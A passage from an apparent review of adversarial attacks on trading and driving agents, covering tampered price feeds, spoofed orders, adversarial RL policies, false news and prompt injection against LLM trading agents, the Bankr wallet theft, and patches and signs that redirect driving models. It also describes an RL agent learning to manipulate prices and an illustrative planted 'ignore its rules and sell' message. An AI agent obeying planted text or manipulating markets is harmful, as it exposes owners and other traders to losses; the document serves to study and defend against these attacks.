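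An attacker who alters live prices has very little time, because a change designed for one set of prices may be useless a minute later. Nehemya and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating a single pattern of small changes in advance from three days of old data, then adding it to the prices that arrived over the next six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or a few cents on a $141 share.

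With the pattern added, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average, although the price rose in only half of the test cases. Random changes of the same size shifted the share of predicted rises by no more than 2 percentage points on average. The attack was least effective in the fifth week, when the market fell sharply several times, probably because it is hard to make a steep fall look like the start of a rise.

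A pattern made for one network also fooled the other two, usually 93% to 95% of the time. Nehemya and colleagues suspect this happened because all three processed the raw prices with the same code. Traders who build on the same open-source software might therefore share a weakness, even if they choose different networks.

Retraining a network on a set containing 40% altered data reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but it also reduced the network's accuracy on normal data from almost 70% to just under 60%. That is a large loss for a trader whose profit depends on being right slightly more often than not. Comparing prices from several brokers would detect the tampering more directly, but it costs money, and feeds that haven't been tampered with sometimes differ briefly too.

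Nehemya and colleagues measured wrong forecasts but did not calculate how much those forecasts would cost a trader or earn an attacker. Their attacker is a dishonest broker, or someone who has broken into a broker's systems or the connection to a client. A rival with an ordinary trading account could not carry out the attack.

### False orders in recorded data

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) came closer to what a rival could do by limiting the attacker to adding orders to the order book. They attacked models that predict price direction from snapshots of the book, rather than trained trading policies.

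A real order stays in the book until the trader cancels it or someone accepts it, so a simulated attack has to carry each false order into later snapshots. If the attacker bids for 1,500 shares at $9.99 and doesn't cancel, the bid should appear in every snapshot until the market price falls to $9.99 and another trader sells to the attacker. Goldblum and colleagues wrote a simple simulation that keeps each false order in the book until the recorded market reaches its price, and then treats it as filled. This lets the attacker plan for an order's effect on later snapshots as well as on the current one.

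A *backtest* is an experiment on recorded data. It takes few resources and uses real prices, but the other traders in the recording never saw the false order, so they cannot react to it. In a live market, some might sell to the attacker at once, filling the false order. Others might also think demand has increased and raise their own bids, which would strengthen the false signal and help the attacker. Because a backtest omits both reactions, it can overstate or understate how well the attack works.

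Ataiefard and Hemmati object that this method still gives the attacker access to the victim's data. That objection seems too harsh, because the researchers changed the recording only to imitate orders that anyone could place. Nehemya and colleagues raise the more serious problem that the order book may have changed completely by the time the attacker has placed all the orders. They therefore expect the attack to be limited to shares that few people trade.

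### Attacks in a market that reacts

Ataiefard and Hemmati gave the attacker no access to the feed and replaced the fixed recording with ABIDES, a simulator in which many programs trade with one another and every order can affect the price. Some programs trade at random, others follow trends, and one is a market maker. Each simulated day ran from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and the agents could act every 20 milliseconds.

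The three victims were all trained by reinforcement learning. One was a basic agent, and another combined three training algorithms and used whichever was performing best. An industry partner supplied the third and kept its details confidential. Each victim faced an adversarial policy that started with the same amount of money and could only trade.

The researchers ran each simulated day twice, once with the adversary and once without. The table shows averages over three versions of the market, with 50 days in each.

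| Victim | Fall in victim's profit | Adversary's loss, as a share of its starting money |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 88% | 17% |
| Combined agent | 74% | 26% |
| Industry agent | 67% | 40% |

The larger reductions in Ataiefard and Hemmati's summary (139.4%, 93.7% and 85.5%) are in profit at individual steps rather than over a whole day.

They also conclude that the adversary spent far less than its victims lost. This comparison doesn't work because the first column is a share of the victim's profit and the second is a share of the adversary's starting money. If both began with $100,000 and the basic agent would normally have made $5,000 in a day, the attack would cost the victim about $4,400 and the adversary about $16,700. For the victim's loss to exceed the adversary's, the basic agent would normally have to make about 19% on its money every day, and the industry agent about 60%.

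The adversary lost money in all nine combinations of victim and market. The attack is therefore a form of sabotage, which might appeal to someone who gains elsewhere from the victim's failure but not to a trader seeking profit. The training partly explains the losses, because the reward put extra weight on changing the victim's decisions to keep the adversary from concentrating on its own returns. An adversary trained mainly for profit might have found a cheaper attack or failed to find one.

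The cause of the victims' losses is also uncertain. Only 10% to 18% of their results came from trades directly with the adversary. Ataiefard and Hemmati infer that the adversary mostly worked by making the order book look unfamiliar to the victim. But its orders also moved prices in the simulation, which could hurt even an agent that was making sensible decisions. In one market, the adversary changed the industry agent's action probabilities by only 16% on average, yet the agent's average reward fell from 0.92 to −1.09.

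Two further tests would help separate these explanations. The first would hide the adversary's orders from the victim but keep their effect on prices. Gleave and colleagues ran a similar test in the simulated robot games, and the victim recovered when it could no longer see the adversary's position. The second test would replace the adversary with a trader that spends the same amount of money at random. If the victims lost nearly as much to that trader, most of the damage would have come from having a large, careless trader in a small market.

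### What the adversary had to know

Ataiefard and Hemmati call their attack gray-box because the adversary did not know the victim's weights, design or training method. It did receive the victim's inputs, including its cash and number of shares, as well as its chosen action and the profit from each action. During training, the adversary's reward also depended on how much it changed the victim's action probabilities.

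The paper argues that traders' decisions are public on many platforms. Even where they are, a rival would not normally see the victim's bank balance or the probabilities behind a decision. The attacker in the experiment doesn't need to edit the feed, but still knows far more than an ordinary competitor does.

An attacker could get some of this knowledge by renting a copy of the agent. *Threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm* (Patel, 2021) describes the plans for FLEXIMAREX, a prototype market in which households, industry and power companies would trade changes in their electricity use. The market's designers intended to train trading bots in a simulator, because learning by trial and error in the live market would cost the owners money, and then offer the bots to customers by subscription.

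Patel notes that any subscriber could have used such a bot to train a stand-in model and then designed a strategy against other customers' bots. Retraining could gradually make those bots differ, which would make the stand-in less useful.

If enough bots made the same mistake, it would harm people other than their owners. In Patel's most serious scenario, an attacker makes many bots in one region demand more energy at once, and the grid fails. Patel analyzed a planned system, and nobody carried out an attack. The scenario also assumes that the attacker can tamper with marketplace data or the bots' training, which is much harder than placing a few misleading orders.

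### Traders who beat automated rivals

Traders have manipulated other people's programs in real markets, though there is no public record of anyone doing this to a program trained by reinforcement learning. In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, worked out how an automated market maker on the Oslo stock exchange changed its prices. The program was run by Timber Hill, part of the US brokerage group Interactive Brokers. When someone bought certain thinly traded shares, the program raised its price by the same amount regardless of how many shares they bought.

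A trader could exploit such a rule with very little money. For example, someone who already owned 1,000 shares could buy 10 more, ten times in a row. The program would raise its price after each one, as if the small purchase were important news. The trader could then sell all 1,100 shares to it at the higher price.

A court in Oslo convicted Larsen and Veiby of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them suspended sentences. The case reached Norway's Supreme Court and ended in their acquittal in 2012. They had made real trades at prices the program offered, whereas a spoofer places orders hoping that nobody will accept them.

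Navinder Sarao, a spoofer in west London, traded futures on the S&P 500, a US share index, on an exchange in Chicago. He used a program that placed large sell orders a little above the best ask and moved them whenever the price moved. Other traders could see a large supply for sale, but buyers rarely reached it. In the terms of the earlier example, he kept q low by placing the orders away from the best price. US authorities charged him in 2015, partly over his trading on the day of the 2010 Flash Crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

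Timber Hill's program followed a rule that someone had written. Both people and programs reacted to Sarao's orders, and most trading programs at the time were also rule-based. Neither case is therefore evidence that a trained policy has failed in a real market.

The Norwegian case helps answer the objection that an attacker could never practise enough. KataGo's adversary needed about a million training games, but Larsen and Veiby found a profitable weakness by watching and trading in the live market, without a copy of the program. Small trades made each experiment cheap, and the program kept responding in the same way. Their success also shows that an outsider can profit from a trading program's weakness after costs, which Ataiefard and Hemmati's adversary failed to do.

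A trained policy would probably be harder to work out by hand. It may react to dozens of inputs at once, so the same small purchase could produce different responses at different times of day. But once Timber Hill knew about the problem, a programmer could change the rule to account for the size of each trade. The owner of a trained policy would have to retrain it and, judging by KataGo's history, retraining may stop the known attack but not new ones.

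### Agents that learn to manipulate

A trading agent can also be the manipulator. Tsaknaki and colleagues asked whether an agent rewarded for trading could learn to push a price up and profit from it. In their model market, buying v shares raises the price by

θ · v^δ,

and selling v shares lowers it by the same amount. Here θ sets the overall size of the effect and δ controls how much the size of the trade matters. If δ were 1, a trade ten times as large would move the price ten times as far. The researchers set δ to 0.1, so it moves the price only about 1.26 times as far. Timber Hill's pricing rule resembled the extreme case, δ = 0, in which size makes no difference.

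This difference makes manipulation possible. Suppose a trader buys ten shares one at a time, and each purchase raises the price by one unit, θ. The shares cost an average of 4.5 units more than the starting price. The trader then sells all ten together at 10 units above the starting price, gaining 5.5 units on each, or 55 in total. The sale lowers the price by only 1.26 units, after the trader has left the market.

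Each trade in the model also has a cost that grows with the square of its size. At the level the researchers chose, the cost in this example would be 330 units, so the trader would lose money. The strategy is profitable only with much smaller trades.

Each attempt lasted 21 steps, and the agent had to finish with no shares. It received the time, the current price and its number of shares, but no information about the formula. After 500 practice attempts, it had learned to buy during the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last one.

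For comparison, the researchers gave two conventional programs the correct formula but had them estimate θ, δ and the trading cost, one from 500 simulated orders and the other from 5,000. A third program was given the true values. The table shows the average profit in 1,000 new simulations at three levels of random price movement. For the two programs that used estimates, the averages also cover 100 repetitions of the estimation.

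| Random movement (σ) | True values known | Estimated from 500 orders | Estimated from 5,000 orders | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 0.0048 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 | 0.0011 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0025 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0020 | 0.0023 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 |

The conventional program, which estimated its values from 500 orders, lost heavily at all three levels of random movement, while the learned agent made a small average profit. The program's estimates were often far off. For example, it estimated δ as 0.99, 0.79 and 0.20 at the three levels, when the true value was 0.1. Such errors made it trade the wrong amounts, whereas the learned agent didn't need the estimates. With 5,000 orders and little random movement, the estimates became accurate enough for the conventional program to do better.

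Tsaknaki and colleagues based the highest level of random price movement on Microsoft shares in April 2018. At that level, they could not distinguish the profit of either the learned agent or the program that knew the true values from luck. If the average and spread of the learned agent's profit stayed the same, it would take about 6,000 attempts to distinguish that profit from luck. The calibration is rough because the researchers calculated how much the price would typically move over a whole order lasting 0.39 days, then applied that much movement at each of the 21 steps. This may have made the market too noisy. The experiment doesn't settle whether the strategy would be profitable in a real market.

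The reward also makes it less clear how much the agent discovered on its own. At each step, it credits the agent with the value of the shares it buys, which favors buying from the start, and the rules force a sale at the end. When the researchers reversed the sign of that part of the reward, the agent learned to sell first. The agent still had to learn how much to trade, and it became less aggressive as training went on. Rewarding only the money left at the end would have better tested what the agent could discover.

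Earlier researchers had given their programs even more help, or a market that was easier to manipulate. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which spoofing was already one of the agent's possible actions, so it only had to learn when to use it. In a 2020 study, a program that evolved its strategy by trial and selection learned to drive a price up and then sell, but it traded against simulated investors who followed trends. None of this work shows that a learning agent has manipulated a real market.

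Even a firm with no wish to manipulate the market could train an agent that does. If the firm rewards the agent for executing orders cheaply, and the training market contains an opportunity like the one above, the agent may learn to use it. Tsaknaki and colleagues suggest building explicit limits on manipulation into such agents. A spoofing law based on intent is hard to apply to an agent that has learned to place and cancel orders because doing so raised its reward. A regulator would have to ask what the firm knew about its agent's behaviour and when it knew it.

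## Misleading trading agents built on language models

In a *language-model agent*, a program sends recent prices, news, social-media posts and the account's holdings as text to a large language model, which replies with an order such as "sell 300 shares". Developers usually train such a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make its answers more useful in general, with rewards based on the quality of the answers rather than trading profit. A few experimental systems also use reinforcement learning to train the model to trade, but most rely on written instructions.

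These agents already handle real money. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect language-model agents to their accounts in 2026, and that Interactive Brokers, the group that owned Timber Hill, followed. Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September, according to the same researchers' audit of trading agents, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026).

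A sentence of plain English can be enough to mislead these agents, so an attacker may not need to train an adversary. Anyone can rent the same commercial model and practise on it, although they won't know the owner's exact instructions. A single attack may also work on many agents, because those that share a model and read the same news could all make the same mistake at once. Of the 15 academic designs in the audit, 12 used a GPT-4-family model.

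### False news, planted instructions and corrupted records

Suppose an agent owns shares in a company called Acme. An attacker posts a false report that Acme's chief executive has been arrested, and the agent sells because it treats the report as true.

The attacker could instead post a message telling any AI that reads it to ignore its rules and sell Acme. If the agent obeys, it has taken text it was only meant to read as an instruction. This is called *prompt injection*, and it works because the owner's instructions and a stranger's post both reach the model as text. (Printed signs can exploit the same confusion in a vehicle.)

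Someone with access to the agent's records could change a holding of 500 shares to zero. The agent might then make a decision that would be sensible only if it held no shares. Tampering with the tool that fetches prices has a similar effect.

Each weakness needs its own remedy. A second news source might expose the false report of an arrest, but a filter that looks for commands would miss it because it contains no commands. Neither would catch the false record, which the agent's owner could find by checking with the broker. The attacks also require different levels of access, since anyone can post on social media but few people can edit an agent's records.

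### Acting on false news

A false post costs an attacker less than a spoofed order, which another trader could accept, leaving the attacker with unwanted shares. Wang and Saxena tested such posts on an agent they built to trade 15 US stocks using GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. Without an attack, the agent repeated its original decision in all 150 trials, so random variation is unlikely to explain the changes under attack. False information changed the decision in 62% of 3,750 trials, while planted instructions changed it in 14% of 3,000.

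Two short reports changed the agent's decision every time, for all 15 shares. One claimed that the chief executive had been arrested, and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflating revenue. When the researchers removed details such as a named source or the word "BREAKING", a claim that had always changed the decision never did. Discounting a claim with no source is reasonable, but an attacker can easily name one, and this agent had no way to check.

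The effect also depended on the agent's original decision. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions to wait but only 12% of decisions to buy.

The 62% success rate applies once the agent has read the false text, because the researchers put that text directly into its input. A real attacker would first have to get a post into the agent's news feed. The figure also includes any change in the order, even one that would not help the attacker.

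Other attacks alter text in ways a human editor would not notice. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines with hidden text and look-alike characters. For example, the Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a", but a computer treats it as a different letter, so a model may not recognize a word that contains it. The researchers fed the headlines to a simulated trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of the news. According to Wang and Saxena's summary, altering one day's headlines lowered the system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. That figure is the worst result across nine language models.

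False news can also mislead newer models. In their audit, Wang and Saxena gave three 2026 models hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold their entire position after reading a version of the fake press release that, in 2000, wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the company Emulex in 16 minutes.

The models responded differently to a false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House, which hackers had posted from the Associated Press's account. GPT-5.6 Luna almost always waited, usually for confirmation. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in only 28% of trials and often identified the tweet as the 2013 hoax. But when the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96% of trials. It seems to have held back because it recognized that particular hoax, which would not help against a new one.

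### Agents with false records

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on an agent's records and tools as well as its news. They replayed prices from one October for about 100 Nasdaq-listed stocks, and each agent started with $5,000. An "adaptive" agent chose which tools to use as it went, while a "procedural" agent followed a fixed series of steps.

In one test, the researchers falsified what each agent read about its own holdings. The adaptive agent always read that it owned none of a particular share, so it kept buying more. The procedural agent always read that it still owned some, so it kept selling, using borrowed shares once its own ran out. The market rose, and the procedural agent lost 61% of its money.

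The same attack raised the adaptive agent's return from 7.8% to 9.8%, because the share it kept buying went up. The attacker controlled much of the agent's trading, yet the owner would have seen a higher return than usual that month. Profit over a short period is therefore a poor test of whether an attack has worked.

Another test replaced the agent's price tool with one that showed Microsoft and Apple shares falling by about 60% and recovering the next day. The agent bought both stocks during the false crash and sold everything during the false recovery. A day later, it acted as if it still owned the Apple shares.

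Fake news cut the adaptive agent's return from 11.6% with real news to 5.3%. The procedural agent returned 5.8% with fake news, which Yan and colleagues call close to normal, and they argue that its fixed steps partly protected it. However, their other tests put its normal return at 0.9% to 1.0%, so this comparison doesn't show that it was protected. The experiment also covered one month and left out trading fees.

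### Dividing the work among several models

Some trading agents divide the work among several copies of a model. Analysts read the news and prices, a trader proposes an order, and a risk manager approves or changes it. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked such systems in simulated trading of four shares and bitcoin over 61 days in early 2026.

Replacing 10% of the news articles with false ones produced the attacker's chosen decision on about 20% of the days when the system would otherwise have decided differently. Planting instructions in 10% of the social-media posts worked on 24% to 30% of such days. Wang and Saxena's news study found the opposite order, with false news working better than planted instructions, but the two studies used different models, feeds and definitions of success. Which kind of text is more dangerous probably depends on the system.

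An attacker who could add text to the risk manager's input succeeded at least 95% of the time, because the risk manager made the final decision. Successful attacks usually had no financial effect. For instance, an order to sell does nothing if the portfolio holds no assets to sell. The median successful attack changed the final value of a $100,000 portfolio by $0, and the average attempt reduced it by $43.

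In another test, three analysts decided by majority vote, and one of them read false news. The attack worked only 0.7% of the time when the news was meant to cause a sale, but 44% of the time when it was meant to cause a purchase. The attacker needs two of the three votes, and on about 45% of the relevant days at least one of the other analysts already wanted to buy. Voting therefore protects the system much better when the honest analysts agree than when they are split.

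These results are for GPT-4.1, and the same designs ranked differently with a Qwen model. Adding more models does not reliably make a trading system safer, particularly if they all read the same false report.

### When a steady score means an inactive agent

A trading agent can appear robust because it hardly responds to the market. *TRADERBENCH* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on recorded cryptocurrency prices under four conditions: unaltered prices, added random noise, added false trends, and added false signals aimed at common trading strategies. The score combined total return, return relative to risk, the share of winning trades and the largest loss along the way.

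Seven of the 12 main models scored between 32 and about 34 under every condition. The researchers count eight of 13 because they include a version of one model that reasons at greater length. The table shows two of the steady models and three others.

| Model | Unaltered | Random noise | False trends | Targeted signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 32.6 | 33.2 | 33.5 |
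| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |

Yuan and colleagues think the steady models probably traded very little or bought once and held. An agent that does this gets about the same result whatever false signals it sees.

Gemma3-27B had the largest fall in score, which would rank it last for robustness by that measure alone, but it scored higher than all seven steady models under every condition. The fall came from random noise rather than from the signals designed to mislead the model, so it is weak evidence that an attacker could exploit it. Each model ran only once, so some of these differences may be luck.

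A useful robustness test has to measure both whether an agent keeps making good decisions when someone adds false signals and whether it changes its decisions when the market really changes. Publishing how often each agent traded would also show whether the steady ones were resisting manipulation or just doing nothing.

### What happens when nothing limits the model

Wang and Saxena audited 15 papers for protections that would still work if the model made a bad decision. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and one widely copied system, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes to reach a decision. Seven of the designs had published code, but none of it enforced a maximum loss or position size outside the model. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its published code contains neither.

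The audited agents were research prototypes, and none of the published code could send an order to a broker. A company that uses one of the designs may add its own limits, so the audit doesn't show that commercial products lack them.

To estimate what missing limits could cost, the researchers simulated a market with 400 agents, each holding 300 shares priced at $100. A false headline about an accounting investigation reached nearly all of them. They sold within about four minutes, and the price fell by almost 10% on average. Selling the same 120,000 shares steadily over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. When the researchers added a rule that froze the agents' orders after a sudden fall, without input from the model, the price fell by 1.1% on average.

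The simulation makes a crash easier to cause than in most real markets. All the agents in a run used the same model and owned the same stock, and the market was about as deep as it is for a thinly traded stock. The result matters most for small companies that are popular with the owners of such agents.

### The Bankr thefts

In May 2026, an attacker stole from users of Bankr, a service whose language-model agent trades cryptocurrency on commands written in ordinary language. Bankr said in a post, reproduced in MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*, that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets and that the company had locked the system while it investigated. It promised to reimburse users.

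An article republished by the crypto exchange MEXC, *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026), puts the loss from the Bankr exploit at $170,000 or more. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, linked the attacker to three addresses that together held $440,000, though some of that may not have come from Bankr.

The explanation of how the attack worked also comes from Xian, who believes the attacker used prompt injection and exploited the trust between Bankr's agent and Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. If the attacker had stolen the wallets' keys instead, this would have been an ordinary break-in and not the model's fault.

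A theft earlier that month shows how such an attack could work. *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (OECD, 2026) reports that someone posted a Morse code message on X that tricked Grok and Bankr's agent into transferring tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated, so the details may be wrong.

If the summary is right, the model contributed to the failure by treating a stranger's coded message as a request to carry out. That mistake cost money only because the agent was allowed to make a large transfer without the wallet owner's approval. A fixed limit on transfers would have reduced the loss even if the model had made the same mistake.

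## Altering what a driving agent sees

A driverless car usually turns sensor data into movement in several stages, and an attacker can interfere at any of them. An attacker outside the car can change only the car's surroundings, for example by putting up a sign or sticking something to the road, while one with access to the car's computer can change the data directly.

### From sensors to steering

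A car's *sensors* typically include cameras and radar, and often lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Perception* software turns their readings into a description of the surroundings, such as "cyclist, 12 metres ahead, moving at 4 metres a second". *Planning* software decides what to do, such as slow down and pass the cyclist once the other lane is clear. *Control* software works out how far to turn the wheel and how hard to brake.

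Errors carry forward through these stages. If someone sticks a pattern on a stop sign and the perception software misses the sign, even a good planner may send the car straight through the junction. The planner can correct the error only if it has other information, such as a map that lists the sign.

An attacker who breaks into a car's computer can also steer the car without relying on a mistake by its perception or planning software. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how the lab's researchers broke into a Tesla's driver-assistance computer and steered the car with a gamepad.

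Some newer systems merge the stages into a single network that takes in camera images and produces a path or even steering commands, so engineers may have no intermediate list of detected objects to check.

### Where reinforcement learning comes in

Driving systems mostly use reinforcement learning for planning, and the training mostly happens in simulation. Researchers at Apple published Gigaflow, the self-play system mentioned earlier, in 2025. Like the Tartu agent, its policy receives the positions of roads and vehicles, not camera images, so a real car would need separate perception software to supply those positions.

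Other developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model that has already learned from human driving. Waymo researchers reported in 2022 that this combination made a driving policy safer in difficult simulated situations than imitation alone did. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, described in 2025, takes camera images and produces a planned path with a written explanation. Nvidia used reinforcement learning late in training to improve the explanations and make the paths match them.

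Researchers have attacked reinforcement-learning policies in simulators and on a small robot. Companies publish little about the software in cars that people can buy or ride in, so these papers don't show how much reinforcement learning is used in those cars.

### A pattern that steers a policy

*Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a fixed object beside the road could steer a policy to a place the attacker had chosen. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning in CarRacing, a simple driving game that shows the track from above. The attacker had white-box access and added a patterned rectangle, 25 by 30 pixels, beside the track.

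The attacker cannot adjust the object as the car moves, so the same pattern has to steer the car the way the attacker wants from every position and angle along the route.

To find one, the researchers first recorded the policy driving with random errors added to its actions. These errors took the car to places it would normally avoid, such as the ground beside the track. They then trained a second network to predict the next image from the current image and action. With this network, they could calculate how a change to the pattern would affect the policy's action, the next image, the next action and so on for 25 steps. They adjusted the pattern to minimize

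Σₜ ‖oₜ − o_target‖², for t = 1 to 25,

where oₜ is the image at step t without the pattern, and o_target is an image of the car where the attacker wants it to end up.

The attack reduced the car's reward over the 25 steps by 18% on a straight track and by 32% in both a left and a right turn. A random pattern reduced the reward by 11% in the right turn and had no effect in the other two cases. The car reached roughly the chosen place but not the chosen orientation. On the straight track, it ended up partly off the road, although the target image showed it completely off.

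Buddareddygari and colleagues do not report a success rate over a larger set of scenes. Their attack also weakened when they moved the object partly out of view. They argue that an attacker could learn how a real road and car behave, since the road is public and cars respond to their controls in familiar ways. That seems reasonable, but the attacker would still need the policy's weights, and a real car does not have an overhead view of itself.

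### A printed patch in front of a robot

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of attack in the physical world. They trained a policy for Vector, a toy robot with a camera, in a small enclosure. The robot could go forward, turn left or turn right. It earned 3 points for moving forward and lost 10 for a collision.

The researchers then printed a patch designed to make the robot choose its worst action, such as one that led to a collision. They changed only the scene, not the camera data. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and people cannot mount a patch in exactly the intended position, so the researchers made it work under many random changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and visible area.

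They made one patch with white-box access and another with gray-box access. For the second, they estimated the gradient by running the policy on slightly altered images. For each pixel i, they calculated

[L(s + δeᵢ) − L(s − δeᵢ)] / 2δ,

where s is the image, L measures how far the policy is from choosing the attacker's action, and δeᵢ is a small change to pixel i alone. This takes two runs per pixel, or 14,112 for an image of 84 by 84 pixels. Influential pixels tend to be close together, so the researchers tested a random sample and then the neighbours of those that mattered most. This reduced the number of runs to between about 1,200 and 6,100.

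The table shows how often the robot chose the attacker's action, over 50 viewing angles.

| Position of the patch | White-box | Gray-box |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 55% | 50% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |

Without access to the weights, the attacker's success rate was only 4 to 10 percentage points lower. However, a robot choosing among three actions at random would pick the action the attacker wanted about a third of the time. The patches to the left and right succeeded about that often, so they may have confused the robot without controlling it. The patch in front gave better evidence of control.

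Pan and colleagues also attacked a policy in TORCS, a driving simulator, by altering its image data. Without an attack, the policy collected a reward of 571 in its first 500 frames. An attacker with gray-box access reduced this to 12, while random changes of the same size did no harm. A single change, calculated from the first ten frames and added to all the later ones, also worked, reducing the reward to 9.

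They argue that changing the road itself, which leaves the policy's observations accurate, may be more realistic. But when they searched for changes in friction and bumps that would bring the simulated car to a chosen state, the car ended up only 9% closer to that state than with a random search. The method worked far better on a simulated hopping robot.

### Two or three false readings

A left turn across oncoming traffic is dangerous for only a few seconds. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary to find those seconds and alter the driving agent's input only then. The adversary learned when to attack, whereas the timed attack on Atari agents followed a fixed rule.

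The attack targeted four policies trained with different reinforcement-learning methods in SUMO, a traffic simulator. As in the left-turn defence experiment described earlier, each policy controlled only the car's acceleration and received data on its own car and the six nearest vehicles. Perception software would supply this kind of data, so the attack took place between perception and planning.

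At each step, the adversary chose whether to attack and which acceleration to try to induce in the car. A standard method then calculated a small change to the policy's input that would push the policy towards that acceleration. The adversary received a reward only for a collision.

The table shows results over 100 turns per test. Ranges cover two methods of calculating the changes.

| Training method | Collisions without attack | Collisions under attack | Average steps altered |
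|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 96% | 2.5–2.7 |
| SAC | 0% | 88–98% | 2.7–3.4 |
| TD3 | 20% | 90–94% | 2.0–2.1 |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 89–94% | 2.8–3.0 |

In lighter traffic, the attack caused collisions in 64% to 84% of turns.

Fan and colleagues claim that their adversary improves "attack efficiency" by at least 130% over one that attacks at every step. This score falls with each step the adversary alters. The constant attack caused about as many crashes (79% to 100%), so the gain comes from altering fewer steps.

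The drivers were also fragile to begin with. The one trained with TD3 crashed in a fifth of its turns without any attack, and false readings that pushed the cars towards random accelerations caused crashes in 38% to 76% of turns. The researchers had trained each driver for only 12,000 steps, so a better-trained policy might crash less often.

Fan and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, but both of their methods for calculating the changes normally need the gradient of the victim or of a stand-in. The attacker must also rewrite the list of nearby vehicles at the right moments. When the researchers let their adversary change the acceleration command directly, as an intruder might, it caused crashes in 94% to 100% of turns.

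### Signs that redirect a language model

Some experimental driving systems use, to help plan, a *vision-language model*, which is a language model that also accepts images. The model answers questions about the camera images, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, and then outputs an action such as "brake". Words on a sign can therefore act as a prompt injection, much like the planted posts that misled trading agents.

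Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed signs for this purpose. Their attacker could query the victim's model and knew its written instructions, but not its weights. A second language model generated short phrases and received feedback on how well each worked. The researchers then searched for the combination of phrase and colours that worked best across a set of images, because an attacker can't know which picture the camera will take. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, a sign reading "Proceed" failed in one set of colours and succeeded in another.

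They tested the signs on DriveLM, a research driving system, using still images from a public collection of driving recordings. An attack succeeded if the model output the action the attacker wanted. With GPT-4o as the model, attacks succeeded on 81.8% of the images used to design the signs and 81.9% of new ones. Without a sign, the model output that action on 2.1% of the new images.

The attack succeeded against InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, on about 55% of the original images and 51% of new ones. But InternVL also output the attacker's action on 33% of the new images without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o.

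The researchers also printed signs and tested them on a small robot car with another vehicle directly in front of it. They put the sign on or beside that vehicle and varied the lighting and positions.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

The percentages show how often the model proceeded when it should have stopped. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that the car could hit something if it moved forward, then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

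These results do not show that cars now on sale are vulnerable. DriveLM is a research system, and the experiments included no production car. Both models were general-purpose models without further training for driving, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Burbano and colleagues expect that training a model for driving would not by itself remove the weakness, but they left testing this for later work.

Success in these tests also does not show that an attack would cause a crash. The DriveLM test scored answers to still images, and the robot test scored answers to photographs from the car's camera. A moving car continually takes new images, and a separate emergency brake might stop it even if the model chose to proceed. The researchers did test a complete sequence of decisions with a simulated drone, which landed on an unsafe roof in 92% of runs when a sign there marked it as safe.

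Drivers have to follow temporary signs and instructions from road workers, so developers can't solve the problem by making cars ignore all text. The car has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation. In the robot test, a rule against driving into a detected obstacle would have been enough, regardless of the sign's text.

### Stickers on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab also attacked the lane recognition in Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires a human driver to pay attention. A neural network found the lanes, and a controller then chose the car's path. The lab describes most of the controller code it examined as "strategy-based choices", which suggests hand-written rules rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

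The lab first tried to hide a lane line. Large changes to the camera image worked, but smaller ones had almost no effect. The researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest patches that worked on a real road. They concluded that the lane recognition was robust, perhaps because Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines.

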